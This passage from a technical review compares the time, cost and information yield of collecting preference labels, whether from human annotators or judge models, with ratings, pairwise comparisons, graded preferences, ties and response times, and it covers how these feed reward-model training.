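Tasks with more material or more questions take longer still. In *EstLLM* (2026), 74 students compared pairs of two-turn conversations in Estonian on three criteria and overall. Their median time for 24 pairs was 2 hours 24 minutes, or six minutes a pair. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), evaluators inspected AI systems' attempts at freelance projects alongside a human professional's version. Judging one attempt took 11.4 minutes, and comparing two took 17.4. If the second attempt accounts for the whole difference, each attempt took 6 minutes and the rest of the task took 5.4.

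The longest times are from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. Experts read a request with up to 17 reference files, ranked two or more finished pieces of work and wrote detailed justifications. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

A judgment that requires more reading doesn't always take longer. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal work such as summaries of court filings and draft contract clauses. The median comparison of two documents took 1.92 minutes, while scoring a single document against a detailed list of criteria took 4.73. Yang and colleagues warn that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they relied on shortcuts, such as favouring the longer document. Such judgments cost less but may also carry less information about quality.

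### What to watch for when timing annotators

Annotators take breaks while the timer is running. Yang and colleagues excluded 56 records of more than 30 minutes from their time calculation, the longest of which was 3,244 minutes, or more than two days. Including that one record would have raised the mean time per judgment from about 4.8 minutes to 5.9. Such records barely affect the median, but budgeting requires the mean, because a developer pays for the slow judgments too. The usual compromise is to remove pauses by a fixed rule and report the rule.

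Annotation times also transfer poorly between projects. Zouhar and colleagues used the same protocol, one translation at a time, in two campaigns. Annotation took 167 seconds per paragraph in the first campaign and 78 in the second, which used different translators and a different selection of translation systems.

The interface can also affect how long a judgment takes. *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023) describes an attempt to improve the interface for six trained annotators, who had spent six months picking the best of five summaries on a plain screen. The new screen let them highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and summaries, and asked them to rank the top few summaries. Judgments took longer, and agreement between annotators fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

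The pilot can't separate the effects of the highlighting, the harder question and unfamiliarity. Agreement had recovered to 0.52 by the last 100 judgments. All six annotators called the highlighting useful, but one never used it. A developer deciding whether a feature is worth the time it takes should therefore check the logs as well as the feedback.

### From minutes to money

Suppose an annotator earns $w$ per hour and takes $T$ hours per judgment. The developer collects $m$ judgments per item and throws away a share $d$. Each item then costs

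$$C = \frac{w\,T\,m}{1-d}$$

for each $m$ judgments kept, plus a share of the cost of recruiting and training.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average pay of $15 an hour, at which a 57-second comparison costs $0.24. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes removing 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, for incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The same losses would raise the price to $0.28 per usable comparison, and three comparisons of each pair would cost $0.85. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or $0.90 a pair with three annotators per pair. The estimate combines figures from unrelated projects, so the close match is partly luck, but it gives the right order of magnitude for short texts. For the 419-second choices of CH-Wang and colleagues, the same wage gives $1.75 per judgment before any losses.

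Training adds little time or money per judgment only if each annotator makes many judgments. De Langis et al. gave annotators two practice items for ten real ones. He et al. used ten tutorial items, but each annotator then made at least 100 judgments.

Judgments cost much more when experts make them. Yang and colleagues estimated that their lawyers' 242 hours, much of it unpaid, were worth $48,500, or about $16 for each of 3,069 judgments. They valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of the others at $125, so about 21 hours at the higher rate account for over 40% of the total. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each AI model on 220 tasks. At more than an hour each, the 1,980 comparisons for each model would take one person a full working year.

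Repeating labels multiplies all of these costs. Gooding and colleagues recount an early case from OpenAI's 2020 paper, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the most common of three answers raised this to 77%. OpenAI still chose to collect more comparisons rather than repeat them, and gathered about one label per summary.

Each repeated label on a pair adds less information than the last, which supports labeling new pairs instead. If annotators agree 72% of the time, are equally accurate and err independently, three labels on the same pair carry 0.69 bits in total, while three labels on three different pairs carry 1.04 bits. The cost is about the same, because each annotator has to read the texts in either case.

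Repeated ratings of the same item are worth paying for when researchers want to study the spread of opinion, or when developers need a test set with labels they can trust. *Artificial Hivemind* has 25 ratings for each of 750 responses, 18,750 in total.

Some labels pass quality checks but go unused. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Slight preferences were especially likely to change, so the researchers tested their models only on strong ones, although they had paid for the annotators' time on both.

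### When a model supplies the label

Developers can also ask a language model which response is better. The cost then depends on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *SP^2DPO* (2026) lists the quantities to record, which combine into

$$C = M\,P\,\rho\,(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}})$$

for $M$ items with $P$ calls each, $T_{\text{in}}$ tokens read and $T_{\text{out}}$ written per call, prices $p$ per token, and a factor $\rho$ for calls that have to be repeated.

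How the calls present the responses makes a large difference. Suppose a model judges eight responses of 500 tokens to a prompt of 1,000 tokens:

| Method | Calls | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Rate each response | 8 | 12,000 |
| Compare every pair, in one order | 28 | 56,000 |
| Compare every pair, in both orders | 56 | 112,000 |
| Rank all eight in one list | 1 | 5,000 |

Sorting would require fewer than all 28 comparisons. But *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that models' pairwise preferences can form cycles, which makes sorting unreliable. Models also tend to favour a response because of its position, so developers often run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the cost. The human annotators in de Langis and colleagues' study showed no preference for the first or second response. Judging the responses together in a list uses the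 fewest tokens, but is also subject to order effects.

Measured costs show a similar gap between ratings and comparisons. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether a judge model can estimate how capable other models are by reading their correct solutions. At September 2026 token prices, scoring solutions one at a time cost $2 to $7, and comparing them in pairs cost $55 to $105. Pairwise comparison was much more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.26 against 1.01 for individual scoring. Individual scores were not significantly more accurate than assuming that every new model is as capable as the average earlier one. Estimating capability is a different task from labelling preferences, but the result shows that the cheapest kind of judgment can be poor value.

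*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports the cost of judging lists in document search, where a judge model read groups of documents and the researchers counted reversed copies as extra calls. Replaying the judgments cost $1.87 per search query in one case and $1.33 in another. These figures aren't directly comparable with the costs of pairs and single scores above, because the tasks and amounts of text differ.

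Judging by a model is far cheaper than human review, even when the model compares every pair. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates $54.90 for a human review of a research proposal and $0.0046 for one comparison by a model, a ratio of about 12,000. When the model compares every pair, the ratio of total costs falls to 823 for 30 proposals and 346 for 70.

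A model's thousandth label should be as good as its first, but its labels share errors in a way that labels from a thousand different people don't. The late-2024 judges in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* underestimated the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. More calls to the same judges would have repeated the mistake. In a study by He and colleagues, three untuned judge models could answer "neutral" but did so in only 1% to 2% of cases when judging harmlessness. A reward model's training data would contain almost no ties, however many such labels the developer bought.

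GDPval allows a rough estimate of how much information a model's label carries. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If all errors were independent, an expert's label would carry about 0.33 bits and the grader's about 0.18. The grader would then give more information per dollar if its labels cost less than 56% of the expert's price. Shared errors weaken the case for the grader as the dataset grows, because extra labels don't remove them. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts for grading and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

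## Ratings against pairwise comparisons in experiments

A few experiments have timed people and measured their errors as they rated and compared the same material. Comparisons did better in most of them, by a margin that depends on whether one counts time per judgment or per item. Ratings did better on some material.

### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

In the broadest test, from 2014, Shah and colleagues set seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers on each. Five tasks had correct answers: the share of a box that a circle filled, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, people's ages in photographs, distances between American cities, and the frequency of piano notes. The other two were matters of opinion, on the quality of taglines for a product and the relevance of images to the search query "Internet". Some workers, chosen at random, gave a number for each item. The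 others saw the items in pairs and picked the item in each pair that they thought had the higher number.

Shah and colleagues converted the ratings into comparisons so that they could measure both methods' errors the same way. They checked which of a worker's ratings on consecutive questions was higher and counted a tie as half an error. For the taglines and images, "error" means the share of answers that disagreed with those of other workers.

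| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, ratings | Median task time, comparisons | Median task time, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Image relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |

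Comparisons had the lower error and the shorter time in every row. However, the times are for whole tasks, and the pair version asked fewer questions. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) reanalyses every task except the circles and lists the number of answers in each. For the ten taglines, 100 workers provided 500 comparisons, either directly or through ratings that were converted to comparisons. That is five per worker, so each worker answered five questions in the pair version and ten in the rating version. The counts for the other five tasks imply that the pair version asked half as many questions there too.

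Dividing the median times by these counts gives the time per judgment.

| Task | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating | Noise reduction needed | Noise reduction estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 50.2 | 34.2 | 34% | 10% |
| Image relevance | 10.5 | 9.3 | 25% | 21% |
| Piano notes | 13.2 | 13.4 | 20% | 41% |
| Ages | 6.2 | 7.0 | 15% | 15% |
| Distances | 10.5 | 19.1 | none | 89% |
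| Spelling mistakes | 36.0 | 65.6 | none | 60% |

A comparison of two taglines took 47% longer than a rating of one. Comparisons were much quicker than single ratings only for distances and spelling mistakes, where a rating required an exact figure. A worker has to read a whole paragraph carefully to count its misspelled words, but may need only a quick look at two paragraphs to guess which has more. But the guesses were poor, and a comparison with a 40% error rate gives only 0.03 bits of information about which paragraph has more mistakes.

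Ratings take less time than pairwise comparisons to relate ten taglines to one another. Ten ratings from one worker put all the taglines on the same scale in 342 seconds. Linking them through comparisons would take at least nine comparisons, or about 450 seconds at the speed of these workers. The pair version took less time per tagline, 25 seconds against 34, because each comparison covers two taglines, but five separate pairs don't show how taglines from different pairs compare.

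The last two columns of the table give the noise reduction that direct comparisons need to match ratings on information per hour, and the reduction they achieved. The needed reduction comes from putting these times into the earlier break-even formula, and the achieved reduction is a rough estimate from the error rates. Under Thurstone's model with a single typical gap between items, the 20% error rate for direct comparisons implies a gap of 0.84 standard deviations of the noise, and the 31% rate for converted ratings implies a gap of 0.50. The piano notes were equally far apart in both formats, so the noise in direct comparisons was 0.50/0.84, or 59%, of the noise in converted ratings.

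By this estimate, comparisons yielded more per hour for piano notes, distances and spelling, ratings yielded more for images and taglines, and the two formats tied on ages. The image and tagline tasks are the most like judging a chatbot's responses.

The estimate is crude. The break-even formula assumes near-ties, which favors comparisons, but real gaps vary from pair to pair. The data favor ratings, because each converted comparison came from two ratings by the same worker, so that worker's severity cancelled out. If different people rate different items, ratings are noisier than in the table. Shah and colleagues also reported higher disagreement figures for direct comparisons in their 2015 paper (44% for taglines and 31% for images), apparently because they counted disagreement differently.

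Some of the differences in error could be due to chance. Given the numbers of answers Rastogi and colleagues list, the standard error is about 3 points for the 4-point difference on ages and about 5 points for the 6-point difference on spelling, even if every answer is independent. Pay may also have affected the error rates. Every worker was paid 20 cents, whichever version they got. At the median times for spelling, that comes to $5 an hour for comparing and $1.37 for counting, so the workers who counted had less reason to take care.

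### Pooled answers and reanalyses

Developers need estimates of quality, and a lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore drew five workers at random from each format, estimated every item's value from their answers and compared the estimates with the true values. They repeated this 100 times for each of the three tasks that allowed it. They rescaled all values to run from −1 to 1 because comparisons alone don't fix a scale.

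The mean squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with ratings, a small difference given that the results varied by about 0.3 from draw to draw. For spelling, ratings had a slightly lower error, at 0.350 against 0.358, but five workers at the median speed would have spent 44 minutes counting mistakes and 12 minutes comparing paragraphs. Comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling.

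Later analyses of the same data cast doubt on the result for distances, the most striking of the seven. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, pooled the workers in each format and found that ratings of distances had a root-mean-square error of 0.258, against 0.304 for comparisons. The order of the pooled ratings correlated at 0.98 with the true order, which is hard to reconcile with individual workers getting 46% of pairs wrong, barely better than guessing. Rastogi and colleagues also found no detectable difference between direct and converted comparisons of distances ($p = 0.75$).

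The spelling times also conflict. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues list a total of 9,706 seconds for all the spelling ratings. About 51 workers gave ratings, and if their median time was 525 seconds, the slower half must have spent more than 13,000 seconds. Either one figure is wrong or the released data differ from those of 2014. The piano notes are the safest evidence for comparisons, since both analyses found that comparisons had a smaller error there.

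Rastogi and colleagues tested whether people compare two items by first giving each a score. If they do, direct comparisons should match comparisons derived from ratings, apart from chance. Across the six tasks combined, the two differed ($p = 0.003$). Among the individual tasks, only ages showed a clear difference ($p = 0.001$); the next lowest p-values were for taglines (0.08) and images (0.19). Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the formats diverge more when the task is subjective. The result for ages may have another explanation. The pairs in that task did not link all ten photographs, so the answers were probably concentrated on a few pairs, and a difference is easier to detect when many people have judged the same pair.

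### Search results

In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) tested the two formats on web pages. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging relevance worked through 51 queries, with about 12 pages for each. They either rated a page on a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Perfect" or chose the more relevant of two pages. The median rating took 6.33 seconds and the median comparison took 2.87 seconds. All six people were faster at comparing.

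Part of this advantage came from the order of the pages. After each comparison, the preferred page stayed on the screen and another replaced the loser, so the assessor seldom had two new pages to read. When one of the pages was new to the assessor, the median comparison took 3.89 seconds, still 39% less than a rating. An annotator who compares two unfamiliar responses to a new prompt has to read both, and so doesn't save time this way.

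Comparisons were also more consistent between people. A second assessor agreed with the first on 74% of direct comparisons and 64% of comparisons inferred from ratings. The second figure depends on how ties are broken, since we can't tell which of two pages rated "Good" the assessor prefers. Carterette and colleagues broke ties by a coin toss, and calculated that direct comparisons would still be significantly more consistent if assessors agreed on up to about 70% of the tied pairs. Ratings would be more consistent if they agreed on more than 80%. Agreement that high seems unlikely, because pairs with equal ratings should be harder to compare than average, and assessors agreed on only 74% of pairs overall.

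At these speeds, an assessor can make 2.2 comparisons in the time of one rating. Whether comparisons save time therefore depends on how many of them each page needs. For 15 pages:

| Method | Judgments | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Rate every page | 15 | 95 s |
| Compare every pair | 105 | 301 s |
| Sort by comparisons, setting "Bad" pages aside | about 40 | 115 s |

Sorting works here because assessors who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C more than 99% of the time. Sorting takes 21% longer than rating but gives a full order, whereas a five-point scale must leave ties among 15 pages. If the developer only needs to separate good pages from bad ones, ratings are the better choice because they take less time.

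### Image quality

In *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk tested four methods on ten photographs, each compressed to three levels and sharpened to three levels. The methods were rating one image, rating an image and its original shown one after the other, choosing the better of two images, and marking on a scale how much better one image was than the other. Seventeen people did the rating tasks and 11 did the paired tasks, doing each task three times on different days.

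The measure of precision was the effect size, the difference between the average scores of two versions divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A method with a larger effect size needs fewer judgments to show that two versions differ. Plain choices had a significantly larger effect size than either kind of rating. For a typical photograph, telling the lightest level of compression from the medium one took 38 ratings of single images or 26 rounds of comparisons. Telling the medium level from the heaviest took 66 ratings or 29 rounds. Showing the original beside the image took longer and did not significantly improve precision. Asking for the size of the difference did not significantly improve it either.

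Mantiuk and colleagues also report how many rounds most people could complete in 30 minutes, where one round covers all versions of a photograph. This measure avoids the problem with the Mechanical Turk times because it includes all the comparisons that a sorting procedure needs. With two versions, most people could complete 170 rounds of comparisons or 65 of ratings. With six versions the figures were 63 and 32, and with eleven they were 31 and 20. The speed advantage of comparisons thus shrank from a factor of 2.6 to about 1.5, because the number of comparisons per version grows with the number of versions, while each version needs only one rating.

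Comparisons were faster and more precise in this experiment. But Mantiuk and colleagues tested only small, visible differences. They warn that ratings of single images may be more effective when the differences are larger, which fits the theory.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured the noise in ratings and comparisons, and the time they took, on TID2013, a larger collection of more than 3,000 distorted photographs. A rating took 7.7 seconds on average and a comparison took 3.4. People spent 3.9 seconds of the rating time viewing the image and 3.8 seconds choosing a point on a 100-point scale. In an earlier experiment with ten-second videos, choosing a rating took 6.1 seconds and choosing between two videos took 1.2. Much of the time that comparisons save in image studies therefore comes from not having to choose a number.

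The ratio of the noise in ratings to the noise in comparisons, which Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call $c$, differed between collections. It was 1.5 for the videos and 1.24 for TID2013, so ratings were noisier in both. It was 0.8 for LIVE, another collection of distorted photographs, where comparisons were noisier. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues recommend estimating $c$ in a pilot study, then using ratings if it is below 1 and comparisons if it is above 1. This rule does not account for the time each judgment takes. When a comparison takes 3.4 seconds and a rating 7.7, comparisons between similar items should yield more information per hour whenever $c$ exceeds about 0.83.

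To compare the two methods at equal effort, they simulated people judging 30 images, using the measured times and a $c$ of 1.24. After about 4,600 seconds, the error was 0.277 with ratings and 0.200 with comparisons. Even after 6,930 seconds, the error with ratings was 0.220. The comparisons benefited from a tournament system that matched images of similar quality in the later rounds, which avoids spending time on obvious pairs.

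### Items that never appear together

Comparisons can place two items on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons links them. The original TID2013 data had no such chains between different photographs, because people had compared only versions of the same photograph. There was no way to tell, for example, whether a blurred lighthouse looked better than a blurred parrot. The researchers collected another 15,000 comparisons, between different photographs and with undistorted originals, to link the separate sets.

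In a check on ten small sets of images, comparisons between different photographs took 3.9 seconds on average, versus 3.3 for other comparisons. They were not detectably noisier, but ten sets are too few to rule out an increase in noise.

Ratings can put unconnected groups of items on one scale without any extra comparisons. A rating of the lighthouse and a rating of the parrot are on the same scale even if nobody sees both. In the Mechanical Turk data on ages, the comparisons alone could not produce a scale because they did not link all the photographs. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues combined the comparisons with the ratings, the error fell from 0.442 for ratings alone to 0.388. They also simulated a mixed design in which the comparisons fell into two unconnected groups and a fifth of the ratings were missing. Its error was 0.207 at about 4,700 seconds, nearly as low as the 0.200 from fully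 connected comparisons.

Combining ratings and comparisons is less helpful when one of them is much noisier. For piano notes, adding ratings to the comparisons raised the error slightly, from 0.316 to 0.334. For spelling, adding comparisons to the ratings raised the error from 0.785 to 0.892.

Data for reward models has the same gaps as the original TID2013. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so their answers don't show how responses to different prompts compare. A few ratings per prompt could fill these gaps if a 5 means the same thing for every prompt, but it may not. Mantiuk and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to use a separate scale for each scene, and an annotator could easily use different scales for an easy question and a hard one.

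### Where ratings hold up

Ratings did well in *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a study of how to score large numbers of texts cheaply. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged how positive or negative 100 Amazon reviews were, with ten judgments per review on each of six scales. The scales included a seven-point one, a slider, and a blank line on which workers clicked to mark a position.

The slider and the seven-point scale both had a reliability of 0.74 for a single rating, meaning that 74% of the variance in ratings reflected differences between reviews. The blank line had a reliability of 0.64. If noise is normally distributed, a reliability of 0.74 corresponds to 0.97 bits per rating, close to the maximum of 1 bit from a comparison of two items. The average of ten ratings had a reliability of 0.96. The ranking of reviews by slider had a correlation of 0.88 with the original reviewers'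 star ratings.

Han and colleagues also ranked reviews by repeated choices of the best and worst of four, a method they treated as the highest standard. They considered it too expensive for large collections and chose the slider, whose results were close to it. They did not compare the slider with plain pairwise comparisons, so the experiment shows only that ratings can be good enough. Amazon reviews also suit ratings, because they range from furious to delighted and most people can place one roughly on a scale without seeing another. Star ratings are themselves ratings of single items, so using them as the ground truth may have favoured the slider.

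The researchers also preferred ratings because of the number of items. They later collected slider ratings of 8,000 conversational replies, most of them written by chatbots, with 40 replies for each of 200 contexts. Comparing every pair of replies within each context would have taken 156,000 comparisons, and sorting them would still have taken around 40,000. Three-quarters of the replies received only one rating.

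Comparisons can lose their speed advantage when they require more reading. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no such advantage, although with only eight participants it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the two tasks would take equally long if participants saved several seconds by not having to settle on a number and spent them reading a second caption.

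### Language-model outputs

Chatbot responses take longer to read than captions. At four words per second, an average item in the helpfulness data that de Langis and colleagues used takes 89 seconds to read for a comparison and 55 for a rating, because a rating requires only one of the two responses. Even if annotators decide about five seconds faster when comparing, as they did with the videos, a comparison still takes 48% longer than a rating. To make up for the extra time, impressions would have to be 34% less noisy in comparisons than in ratings, the same reduction that was needed but not achieved in the tagline task. The required reduction is probably smaller, because annotators skip part of what they are shown.

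The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared documents faster than they scored them, but each score required going through a detailed list of criteria. Their times don't show how long an overall rating would have taken.

The translators in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) scored two items side by side, which has some of the advantages of both ratings and pairwise comparisons. They read the source only once, and a translator in a severe mood lowers both scores together. Unlike a simple choice between the items, the scores also record the size of the difference.

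When a language model does the judging, the accuracy of the format can matter more than its price. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), individual scores were barely informative, though they were so much cheaper than comparisons that a developer could buy many for the price of one comparison. Averaging many scores would remove most of the error if their errors were independent, but if the judge gives a similar score to almost everything it reads, more scores won't separate the models.

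## Strength of preference, ties and response time

An annotator who has just read two responses usually knows more than which one is better, but a plain comparison records only that choice. Asking how much better the winner is takes little extra time because the annotator has already done the reading. Software can also log how long the choice took, without any extra work from the annotator.

### What grades add to a choice

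A plain choice between two responses yields at most 1 bit. With $m$ possible answers, the ceiling is $\log_2 m$ bits, so adding a "same" option raises it to 1.6 bits, and offering "much better", "slightly better", "slightly worse" and "much worse" raises it to 2. For Llama 3, Meta collected four strengths of preference in each direction, so there were eight possible answers and the ceiling was 3 bits. But Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta treated the two strongest grades as the same in training and left out every pair with a weaker grade, though annotators had read those pairs too.

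Thurstone's model gives a rough estimate of how much information the extra answers can supply. Suppose an annotator perceives the gap between two items with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. With four grades, the annotator answers "much better" or "much worse" if the perceived gap is larger than $\sigma$ in either direction. With a tie option instead, the annotator answers "same" if the perceived gap is smaller than $0.6\sigma$ in either direction. The table shows the Fisher information about the true gap, as a share of the information from observing the perceived gap directly.

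| True gap | Plain choice | Choice or tie | Four grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 81% | 88% |
| $1\sigma$ | 44% | 66% | 78% |
| $2\sigma$ | 13% | 31% | 46% |

A choice on a four-grade scale carries 39% more information than a plain choice when the two items are nearly tied. At a gap of $2\sigma$ it carries 3.5 times as much, because nearly all annotators pick the same item but still differ over whether it is much better. If choosing a grade added five seconds to a 57-second comparison, information per hour would rise by 27% even for near-ties.

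These figures are for annotators who all use the same thresholds. Suppose instead that half the annotators answer "much better" from $0.5\sigma$ and the other half only from $1.5\sigma$. If the developer pools their answers, the 88% falls to 78%, and the gain over a plain choice shrinks from 39% to 22%. Estimating each annotator's thresholds would raise the 78% to 83%.

If annotators grade the strength of their preferences erratically, a developer can merge "much better" with "slightly better" to recover the plain choice. The developer then need not be worse off than with plain choices, as long as asking for a grade doesn't change which response people pick. Merging can't recover a choice from a tie, and an annotator who answers "same" to everything supplies no information.

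### Training a reward model on grades

Liu, Pan and colleagues turn each answer into a number $z$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same". If the reward model gives the first response a probability $P$ of winning, the loss is

$$-z\log P - (1-z)\log(1-P)$$

With $z = 1$ this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With $z = 0.5$ the loss is lowest when both responses have the same score, and with $z = 0.75$ it is lowest when the scores differ by 1.1.

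The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first response. If 80% prefer it, plain choices average 0.8 with a variance of 0.16. A mixture of 60% "better" and 40% "same" also averages 0.8, but its variance is only 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that under this assumption, finer labels never make a reward model more prone to fitting noise than plain choices do. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Annotators may not be good at guessing this share, and averaging won't help if their guesses err in the same direction.

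Liu, Pan and colleagues used labels from a large reward model instead of people in their experiments. They trained two small reward models on these labels and measured the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark with material from outside the training data.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
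| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding one middle option. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the results for all four kinds of label were within one percentage point of each other.

The simulation overstated the accuracy of the graded labels. When 80% of people would prefer the first response, the simulated plain choice was wrong 20% of the time, but the simulated three-level label was always "better" or "same" and never ranked the second response higher. Real annotators who prefer the second response will say so on either scale.

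Grades from real annotators have helped much less. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used the MultiPref dataset, in which 227 annotators compared chatbot responses and graded each preference as clear or slight. Using these grades raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 52.6% to 53.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.41$). The method could use a grade only by pairing the comparison with one that the same annotator had graded differently. A third of the comparisons had no such partner, so a better method might get more out of the grades.

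They also tried a loss like that of Liu, Pan and colleagues, with $z$ based on the votes of four annotators. Depending on how they computed $z$, the score rose by 0.5 points or fell by 0.4, and neither change was significant.

### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties. An extension from 1967, the Rao-Kupper model, adds a parameter $\lambda \ge 1$ for how readily people call a tie:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + \lambda e^{r_2}}$$

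The probability of a tie is the probability that neither item wins. For two equally good responses, this is $(\lambda - 1)/(\lambda + 1)$, or one-third when $\lambda = 2$. Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the extra parameter unnecessary because a reward model needs to score responses, not predict ties, so they set $z$ to 0.5.

With the number of training pairs fixed at 32,768, accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than two points when up to three-quarters of the pairs were ties. When all of them were ties, accuracy fell to 44% and 49%, since a reward model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

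For *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) had workers on the site CrowdFlower judge web pages for 12 search queries. For each query, the workers compared all 66 pairs of 12 pages, with at least three judgments per pair. One version of the task forced a choice, and the other also allowed "equivalent", which workers chose 39% of the time.

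| | Forced choice | Ties allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer after reading | 1.79 s | 2.07 s |
| Total time | 34.2 s | 32.4 s |
| Agreement between workers (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Consistent triples of pages | 96% | 75% |

The tie option had no clear effect on time ($p = 0.10$ for answering and 0.17 for the total). Workers agreed much less when they could choose a tie. The larger number of options doesn't seem to be the reason, since counting every tie as a win for the same side left kappa at about 0.25. When Hui and Berberich looked only at whether workers called a pair a tie, kappa was 0.07, so the workers had almost no shared idea of how small a difference had to be to count as one.

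The inconsistent triples also came mostly from ties. Of the triples without ties, 98% were consistent, compared with only 32% of those with two or more. Even a perfectly steady judge would produce some inconsistent triples, because if A is slightly better than B and B is slightly better than C, both differences may be too small to notice while the difference between A and C is not. A developer who sorts items by comparisons therefore still needs to compare A with C when both have tied with B.

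Hui and Berberich conclude that forced choices are of higher quality than judgments that allow ties, partly because they agreed better with trained assessors. This better agreement depends on how one scores the pairs that the assessors graded equally, since a forced choice can't record a tie. Hui and Berberich counted half of these pairs as agreement, which gave a kappa of 0.53 for forced choices and 0.42 with ties allowed. Without that credit, forced choices had the lower kappa, at 0.36.

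On the pairs where the assessors had a preference, the combined forced choices were right 81% of the time. With ties allowed, the combined answers were right 62% of the time, wrong 7% and tied 31%. By the entropy formula, forced choices give 0.30 bits per pair about which page is better, and answers with ties allowed give 0.36, even if the developer discards every tie. Workers who were unsure apparently called a tie where they would otherwise have guessed, which helps because a missing label does less harm than a wrong one.

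### Why quick choices suggest large gaps

People tend to choose quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when two are close. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at a speed equal to the quality gap $r$, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches $+a$ and the second when it reaches $-a$. The choice probability and mean deciding time are then

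$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2ar}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(ar)}{r}$$

with a mean time of $a^2$ at an exact tie. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model up to a change of scale, so the drift-diffusion model leaves the usual treatment of choices intact and adds a prediction about time. For $a = 1$:

| Gap $r$ | Chance of picking the better item | Mean deciding time | Fisher information, choice alone | Fisher information, choice and time |
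|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Between a gap of 2 and a gap of 3, the choices hardly change but the mean time drops by 31%. Recording the time adds no information at a tie, but at a gap of 3 it makes a choice about 34 times as informative. The information in a timed choice equals the mean deciding time because, in this model, every moment of deliberation provides the same amount of information about the gap. An hour spent on obvious pairs would still yield less information than an hour on close ones, because annotators have to read each pair as well as decide.

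Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the model to train reward models. If $Y$ is $+1$ when the annotator picks the first response and $-1$ otherwise, then for $a = 1$ the gap is the mean of $Y$ divided by the mean of $T$. Developers rarely have enough answers to one pair to take these averages, so the method works in two stages. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model first provides a rough gap $\tilde r$ and an expected time $\tilde t$ for each pair. The final reward model then learns the gap $r$ by lowering

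$$\left(Y - (T - \tilde t)\,\tilde r - r\,\tilde t\right)^2$$

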